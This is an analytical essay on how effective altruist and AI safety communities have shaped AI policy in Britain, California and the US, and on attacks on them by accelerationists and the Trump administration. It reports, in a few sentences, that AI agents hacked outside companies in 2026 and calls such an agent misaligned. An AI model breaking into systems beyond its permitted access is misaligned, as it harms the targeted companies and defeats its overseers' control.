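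Some philosophers doubt that more democracy would make people safer. Gibbons and a co-author argue that nobody knows which political systems best reduce existential risk, so societies should experiment with different ones. But if nobody knows, there is no reason to think a few donors and scholars in Oxford and California would do better than voters. Longtermists can also point out that future people have no vote, and that a majority today might sacrifice them for its own comfort. This is a weakness of democracy, but future people did not choose longtermists to represent them either.

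A further, pluralist reply is that different groups of donors can pursue different ideas of the good, as charities always have. This works well for a charity that hands out bednets, which people can refuse, but less well for advice to governments on rules that would bind everyone. Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore still holds in part. A small group needs no special mandate to study how to prevent extinction, since almost everyone wants to avoid it, but it does need one to decide which future humanity should aim for or which freedoms people should give up on the way.

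### AI ethics against AI safety

The dispute over present harms is mainly between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and the exploitation of workers. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes what the two camps say about each other. Some ethics researchers suspect that elites worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to affect them. They can cite Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in an interview about harms such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but the same is true of every problem short of extinction, including malaria.

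*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) measured what each field publishes, using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of papers and overtook ethics, which was at 6.0 per cent in 2025.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
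| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety cannot claim to protect humanity while it leaves out anti-Black racism, and they trace the omission to the eugenic ancestry that Gebru and Torres describe. Their figures support the claim that AI safety leaves out racism better than they support this explanation for it. By their definitions, a paper on social bias in a language model normally counts as ethics, so few safety papers would be expected to discuss race. They acknowledge this problem and also measure the vocabulary each paper uses, which avoids it. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in terms of safety.

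Testing this explanation would require comparing safety papers with papers on general machine learning. Silva and Oduro did not code the latter for race, so their study cannot show whether safety researchers ignore it more than other engineers do. Most safety papers concern technical subjects such as the inner workings of models, and 94 per cent rely on automated measurements. Only 28 of them, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. If the field were preoccupied with the apocalypse, its researchers would presumably have published more on these subjects, although some publish on forums instead of at conferences.

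The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of the total stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, so safety research did not simply displace ethics research. At the machine-learning and language conferences, though, their share had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025.

The omission matters more in the frameworks that AI companies use to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as partial exceptions. This is the best evidence for a harmful political effect, because a company can meet its own safety standard while its product treats Black users worse. Several of the papers also found that some safety measures, including filters for toxic language, disadvantage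 speakers of African American English. A safety team could accept this as a failure of its own work and still hold the same view of extinction risk.

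## The attack from accelerationists and the Trump administration

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen grouped AI ethics and AI safety together as enemies, though researchers in the two fields may distrust each other. He described a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. 404 Media quotes the names he gave it, which include "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He wrote that these enemies were "not bad people—but rather bad ideas", and he did not list effective altruism among them. 404 Media also says he called any obstruction of AI murder, but he was writing only about deaths that AI would have prevented.

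Over the next three years, accelerationists and Trump officials went from attacking ideas to attacking a movement, and then the head of one company.

### From bad ideas to a "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In September and October 2025, Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power shortly before the end of the world. According to recordings obtained by The Washington Post, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel used to fund Yudkowsky's institute.

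Thiel's underlying argument is that a tyrant could take over the world by talking constantly about catastrophe, because frightened people will give up their freedom for safety. Cremer and Kemp have a similar worry about emergency powers. This concern is a good reason to ask what powers a safety measure would create and who would hold them, but it does not show that the danger is invented. A treaty limiting what a few companies may build would also fall far short of a world government.

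Trump's officials made a more practical accusation, that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. Vice President JD Vance suggested this in Paris in February 2025, where he also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes this accusation as a common view among Trump officials at the time. When Trump signed his AI plans that July, Fortune (2025) called the event a victory lap for accelerationists. Their leader in Washington was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host whom Trump had put in charge of policy on AI and cryptocurrency.

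Sacks called the opponent the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reported in November his claim that Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited polls in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But Chinese and American respondents were judging different companies under different governments, and many other things could explain the gap. To support his explanation, Sacks would need to show that Americans' opinion of AI fell as the grants grew, or that opinion of AI stayed high in similar countries where the donors spent little.

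By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily policy work, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He remained an adviser to Trump, and his name for the opponent stayed in use.

### September 2026

A warning from the AI industry itself triggered the September campaign. After several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk did the same. Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming elections and competition from open-source AI.

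*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) recounts that Trump took up the theme on Monday 14 September, posting repeatedly about a "sick conspiracy" and putting fear of AI in the same class as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was giving an interview on stage at the podcast's summit in Los Angeles. Over the speaker, Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax.

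A hoax requires someone who knows the story is false. The agents' break-ins had happened, although they do not show that AI will take over the world. Trump also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. One obvious answer is that they believe the warnings. Vance had suggested they wanted to hurt their rivals, which is possible, but rules that crippled the leading companies would be a poor way to do it.

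The Defense Department framed the dispute as one about patriotism. Early that week it posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, a department under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

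The department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months before its post, and had just lost when Michael criticised the company's supposed beliefs. It had blacklisted Anthropic, Michael had written the memorandum justifying this, and a federal judge had overturned the decision in August. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), however, dates the feud from the department's post and calls it seemingly unprompted.

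Gold's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, published by the news site Semafor on 17 September 2026, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The campaign brought into national politics a movement that most voters had presumably never heard of.

### The memo about Dario Amodei

The following week a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy for Axios (*Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, 2026). A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote the memo, so *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by eNCA, is slightly misleading when it refers to "a White House memo".

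The adviser wrote in the memo that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also mentions abortion, veganism, rights for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried, but doesn't directly connect the first three to Amodei. The adviser names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. Daniela's husband is Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The adviser calls these connections "The Anthropic knot".

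Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document describing how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member of the movement.

They can choose what to call themselves, but their denials do not change the family connection or the deep ties that Time magazine found among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep its distance, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a quarrel with the president could worry investors. AFP describes Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days, but the memo overstates his role, since he founded neither Giving What We Can nor GiveWell.

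Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown, so Amodei's call for one does little to explain why he was the target. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's allies saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

### After the memo

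Conservative newspapers and websites joined the attack in the autumn. The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". The movement's organisations decided to explain themselves more. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that its ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if this meant nobody told its story.

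Peter Singer answered the Pentagon and the memo in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026), pointing out that effective altruists were warning a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted. The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents support this point. But Singer also defines "misaligned" AI as AI with a propensity to want to destroy humanity, which makes the worry sound stranger than it is. A misaligned system is one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, so an agent that breaks into a company's computers can be misaligned without wanting to destroy humanity.

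The administration meanwhile kept dealing with Anthropic, the company its allies were attacking. Trump signed voluntary safety commitments with AI companies on 29 September, and on 3 December the White House listed Anthropic among six that had agreed to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters. But Axios reported that month that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's latest legislative proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning a company's attempt to get rules written in its own favour.

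### Would regulation help China?

The administration has a serious argument about China. If advanced AI will give one country the best weapons and the strongest economy, an American slowdown would not remove the danger, because Chinese companies would catch up and a government that Americans cannot vote out would decide how to use the technology. Even someone terrified of AI could therefore want American companies to hurry.

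This argument appeals to people outside Trump's party. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reports that many Democrats in Washington present AI as the space race of a new cold war. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) objects that once officials treat American primacy as a matter of national security, they can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. This is a fair warning about how officials might use the argument, but it does not refute the argument itself.

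The argument works best against a pause by the United States alone. Forlini reports that Trump also rejected an international slowdown. To justify that, Trump would have to show that China would refuse to join or would cheat. China might do either, but the United States cannot find out without negotiating. The argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful system will be able to control it. If nobody can, there is no benefit to finishing first. A country that is ahead also has some time for testing before others catch up.

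### Who pays for the warnings

The complaint about donors is based on real money and connections. *Misanthropic Altruism*, an essay that Compact published and Pirate Wires (2026) reprinted in July, counts $1.25 billion in 2025 from six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Dustin Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round. The round was in early 2021, around when Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan joined the Biden administration. A donor who funds research, advocacy and policy careers while also investing in an AI company could influence the rules in several ways without most voters noticing.

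Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two events in the same few months may be unrelated. Effective altruists also give heavily to global health, so much of the $1.25 billion presumably did not go to AI policy. Buchanan's record also fits badly with the claim that these people are helping China. The Examiner credits him with helping to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy meant to hold back Chinese AI.

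Critics have extended the complaint to conservatives who worry about AI. Effective altruists had a part in starting Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI safety on the right. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some Trump allies wonder whether the group is "astroturf", a campaign that hides big donors behind apparent popular support. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. Bannon probably formed his own opinion even if donors paid the staff who organised the letter, but voters may still want to know who those donors were.

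Opponents of regulation have rich networks too. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund that defends the AI industry. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring new AI safety standards. Bores was not close to leading his race for Congress, and the attack boosted his campaign. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, finds that 12 of the 13 members of Trump's council of science advisers are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Sacks co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, who used to be Thiel's chief of staff at Thiel Capital.

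*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by the watchdog publication Model Republic in November 2026, concludes that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and others defended selling chips to China. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Most of the others disclosed nothing, so the evidence of payment is indirect, and Model Republic is a critic of AI companies. If its account is right, some of the money behind the attack on "doomers" also helped promote selling China the chips it needs to catch up.

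None of this excuses the safety donors, because a second group of rich people with undue influence would make the problem worse. But Coefficient Giving at least publishes a database of its grants, though an incomplete one.

### Shrimp, families and voters

The essay in Compact begins with a parent who loves a daughter's smile more than a stranger's. It accuses effective altruists of treating this preference as an evolutionary defect and of giving every sentient being, anywhere and at any time, the same moral claim. This view could be a problem in government, whatever its merits as private ethics, because Americans expect their officials to put Americans first. An official who gave equal weight to foreigners, animals and people not yet born might impose burdens on voters to benefit others who cannot vote, and the voters would have good reason to object.

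The description is partly true. MacAskill's definition counts everyone's wellbeing equally, at least provisionally, and some effective altruists seriously argue that shrimp matter. But the definition applies to the resources people set aside for doing good, and it does not require parents to love their children less. Singer writes that effective altruists, through GiveWell, have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. This is about $4,100 per life, close to the usual estimate for bednets. The donors gave voluntarily, so no American family had to give up anything. Effective altruists who work in government, however, spend other people's money and write rules for them, so the objection still applies to them.

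The attack has much less force as an argument about AI, because people with ordinary values are also worried. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Singer cites another poll in which more than two thirds were concerned about the pace of development. Curi and Caputo call AI safety a bipartisan issue, and Bannon, who is not a longtermist, is worried too. The movement seems to be closer than Trump to the public's view of whether AI is dangerous.

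That does not mean the public shares the movement's priorities. Many of those worried about AI may care more about jobs or their children than about distant generations, and respondents could interpret "at least a moderate risk" very differently. Forlini also suggests that anti-AI feeling has grown since the administration began its campaign. One poll cannot show such a change, and even if it happened, the hacks and the industry's own warnings are at least as likely to have caused it as the attack on effective altruism.

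### Critics outside Trump's camp

Some Democrats and investors share the memo's hostility to the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous", and that their claims about AI safety are "bullshit". The investment gives the donor a reason to dislike regulation, but the remarks show that people who don't support Trump can also be angry with the movement.

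Critics on the left object to the same concentration of wealth for nearly opposite reasons. Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. In this view, the movement serves rich technologists, whereas Sacks accuses it of trying to hold their industry back. The two views are closest on the charge of regulatory capture, since rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow might restrain the industry while protecting those companies. Whether a particular law does this depends on what it requires and whom it exempts.

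Critics also disagree about whom effective altruists neglect. Trump's adviser complains that they care too much about strangers, while Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that they care too little, because the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It notes that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was convicted of fraud. Jacobin's criticism fits AI safety fairly well, since one foundation often pays for a researcher's first course, training and salary. That foundation's malaria grants are an exception, because they mostly help people who have probably never heard of effective altruism.

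## What they have changed in AI policy

Trump's officials and their left-wing opponents dislike effective altruism for different reasons, but both assume it has a lot of power. Money and connections are only weak evidence of power, because a foundation can fund dozens of people in Washington without changing any laws.

### Three grades of influence

The weakest form of influence is access, where officials meet, hire or take advice from people in these communities. Calendars, staff lists and grant records can prove it. A stronger form is setting the agenda, where officials take up a problem they would otherwise have left alone, or start to describe it in the communities' terms. Showing this requires comparing what a government said before and after the contact, and checking who else was pressing the same point. The strongest form is changing a decision, so that a law, a budget or an institution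 turns out differently.

Proving that a group changed a decision requires a view of what would have happened without it. Suppose a minister had a 70 per cent chance of setting up a testing institute anyway, and campaigners raised it to 90 per cent. They deserve credit for the increase of 20 percentage points, though they would probably claim credit for the whole institute. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaigners, but one can look at similar governments that had less contact with them, at what the same government did about related problems, and at how a draft changed after they saw it. The same test should apply to claims that companies lobbying against regulation stopped a bill.

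### Routes into companies and governments

Some of the communities' earliest influence was inside AI companies. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the foundation recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years more to form a partnership than to fund research. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked only on AI's risks, got $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy (2017).

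The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, with early money from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. These ties prove access to two leading companies, but the effect of the board seat is much less clear. Someone on the funder's side later said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes.

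The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship for people with technical knowledge. It trains them for about ten weeks, helps them find a post in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank, and pays them for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for its first class.

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the foundation was paying more than a dozen AI fellows, some of whom were already involved in negotiations over AI laws. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists some of the offices Politico had identified. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely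 related issue. A fourth fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded that he had run the programme independently of Open Philanthropy, that fellows and their hosts choose what to work on, and that Horizon turns down donors who want a particular policy. Michael Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the objections of AI companies.

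Zwetsloot answers the charge that donors give the fellows orders, but a donor does not need to do so if the people it pays already share its worries. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for their views, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped to write it. The placement shows that the fellow had access to a senator's office, but even if the fellow did help with the bill, Banks might have introduced it anyway, because many Republicans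 want to keep chips from China for reasons unrelated to effective altruism.

**Think tanks.** The RAND Corporation comes closer to showing that it changed a decision. Open Philanthropy has given RAND $2.5 million to spend as its head, Jason Matheny, sees fit. Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action, the Washington Examiner reports. But a think tank's head has reason to tell staff that their work mattered. The United States had already begun restricting technology exports to Chinese companies under the first Trump administration, so RAND could at most have changed the details.

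The Future of Life Institute tried public pressure. Its open letter of March 2023 asked developers to pause work for six months on any system stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The pause did not happen, but a Conservative MP cited the first letter in Parliament, and both letters contributed to the British government's change of course that year.

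### Britain's summit and safety institute

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that put growth first and called it premature to regulate models like the one behind ChatGPT. By November it was hosting the first international summit on AI safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, helps to reconstruct the months between:

- On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records. They discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.
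- In June, Sunak announced the summit. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the letter calling for a pause, took over a £100 million taskforce that the government had set up largely to build national AI capability. Its focus moved to safety.
- In September, it became the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- On 2 November, the second day of the summit, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

Taxpayers funded the institute and Sunak made the decisions, but people close to the communities supplied much of the expertise. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that in June its department had employed a single researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. It said he had "materially influenced" much of the government's safety work. Rajkumar was a doctoral student of David Krueger, who also joined the taskforce and had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy.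 Christiano became an adviser, as did the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a family doctor. Three of the first four partner organisations had received money from effective altruist donors.

Most of the opposition came from people who study present harms. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called the focus on existential risk a dangerous distraction. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs. Wang reads this as a challenge to the summit's whole definition of safety. The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy.

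The communities clearly helped to set the agenda. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". Five years later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was talking about extinction. How much the communities changed his decisions is less clear. The Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London on AI ethics, so the idea of a summit did not come from them. Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit, and Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* treats the event as his own political bet.

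The institute is better evidence of the communities' influence. ChatGPT was just as startling in other rich countries, yet the UK government says its taskforce was the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Without Hogarth, Rajkumar and the organisations they brought in, Britain would probably still have held some kind of AI summit and spent the £100 million, but probably not on testing models for catastrophic risks.

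The campaigners got much less on regulation. Before the summit, *Taking control* (2023) said that an "adequate" summit would agree in principle to limit the growth of AI systems and require proof that very advanced systems were safe before anyone developed or deployed them. The summit did not meet that standard. Its main results, according to Quartz, were a declaration about the biggest threats, a deal to vet companies' models before release, and an expert panel.

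### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that propose a bill or help develop it. They were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Musk supported the bill. Trade associations, OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed it. It passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 and, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), the Assembly by 49 to 15.

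The communities' language had reached the legislature's official analysis of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opens with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees and adopts the letter's phrase about loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The analysis calls the bill's requirements the bare minimum Californians should expect.

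Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in risky settings. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe to act, and he appointed a working group to find a better approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

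| | SB 1047, as of June 2024 | SB 53, as of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take safeguards against catastrophe, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of one | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
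| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch a model off | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2028 | None |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million |

The fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company required to publish a plan. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists about a dozen concessions Wiener made to meet objections. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm as a co-sponsor. Anthropic supported the bill,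 but much of the rest of the industry still opposed it or wanted changes.

One of Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the first bill was that it covered only the biggest models, but he then signed the second bill, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It changed companies' duties much more than it changed which models were covered. This suggests that the burden on industry mattered more to him than the threshold, although he could answer that a rough threshold does less harm in a law that mainly requires disclosure.

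California is the clearest case of the communities changing a decision. Newsom's other AI laws give some idea of what the state would have done without them. In the month before the veto, he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI, and the subjects he mentions include deepfakes, privacy and threats to jobs. None of these concerns required a law about AI systems that escape their developers' control. SB 53 explicitly names this danger, and the law probably would not exist without the groups that sponsored the earlier bill. But Senator Wiener's office describes SB 53 as writing into law what the leading companies had already promised to do. The communities largely determined the law's subject, but its opponents did much to limit what it required.

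### The United States in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The communities' courses and grants have helped many people get jobs at AI companies, but working at one does not make someone a rationalist or an effective altruist. In September, after AI agents had hacked outside companies, several chief executives called for a slowdown. Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax, then signed the White House accord fifteen days later.

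Under this voluntary accord, six companies have promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January. Trump and the companies made these decisions, and the companies will pay for them.

There is no good evidence that the employees' letter changed Trump's decision, even though the decision came after it. The employees had asked for international work on pacing AI but got auditors instead. The hacks and the chief executives' own calls are more obvious reasons for his change of course, and voluntary promises also carried little political risk for him before an election. The letter may have helped to put pacing on the agenda, since the chief executives took up the same theme within weeks.

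White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs (funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections) had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November's midterm elections. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, adds that their candidates won all of their safe races. A campaign group's advertised success rate can therefore mislead if it includes races its candidates were certain to win.

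Pro-safety groups were delighted with the results. One of them, Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Transformer, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund, also judged that the pro-safety groups had done well (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

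The results have simpler explanations than the influence of AI safety advocates. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and most of the Republicans backed by the AI super PACs lost, as did many other Republicans. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that anger about data centres helped to shape key races, but people who object to a data centre near their home may have no view on superintelligence. Even Transformer thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It did think strong AI laws had become much more likely, though Trump would have to sign them.

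Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the AI industry's super PACs changed tactics during the campaign after a backlash from both parties.

### Money on each side

Each side says the other spends more, and both can find figures to support this. The sums below count different things.

| Who | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Nearly $69 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects in 2022 |
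| Horizon | $2.66 million | Everything it spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit |
| Good Ventures | $11.8 million | Gifts to Horizon in 2023 |
| Crypto and AI super PACs | $250 million | The 2026 midterms, for both industries |
| Future of Life Institute | Over $600 million | Money received for work on existential risk from AI |
| Donors around Coefficient Giving | $5.9 billion | A hostile count of all their spending so far |

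The five technology companies spent about 26 times as much on lobbying as Horizon spent in total. But they were also lobbying on tax, competition and privacy, and a fellow who works in a senator's office may have more influence than an outside lobbyist. The figure for the Future of Life Institute comes from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). It is not comparable with an annual budget because it is a single gift, which can pay for many years of work.

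The largest figure, $5.9 billion, comes from a Bull Moose Project report, which the New York Post covered and Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes. That total probably includes a great deal besides AI policy, since Coefficient Giving has spent heavily on malaria and other causes. The report also counts $611 million in political donations, which is more relevant to AI policy. It says that 99.8 per cent of the candidates who benefited were Democrats, but many rich donors give to Democrats for reasons unrelated to AI.

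The industry has probably spent more than the safety donors on direct lobbying and election advertising. The donors have spent more on research, training and salaries, which take longer to have an effect and are harder for voters to see. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* says the industry's lobbying increased sharply in 2025, with $100 million super PACs and advertising campaigns worth millions more. Companies would have had little reason to spend so much if they thought the safety groups were harmless.

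### What else could explain the changes

AI's own progress is the most important rival explanation. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and politicians who had ignored AI for years needed a policy. Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at Cambridge, said that year that groups like his had been petitioning the British government for a long time and were probably no better at it than before: "I just think the world's gotten worse." Progress explains why governments began to listen in 2023, but not why some of them worried about extinction as well as discrimination or copyright. The communities had spent years developing arguments, building organisations and training people, and officials needed help quickly, so they used what was available.

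Incidents explain more of AI policy in 2026 than they did earlier. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems, people could see a need for outside auditors without having read Bostrom. The communities had predicted this kind of trouble, which gave them some credibility, but a government with no contact with them would also have had to respond.

Public opinion favours the same direction, and politicians who want votes have their own reasons to act. But the pressure to act has limits. In early 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and said he would need to know the actual threat before he could legislate. By then IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were part of a loose campaign against strict rules.

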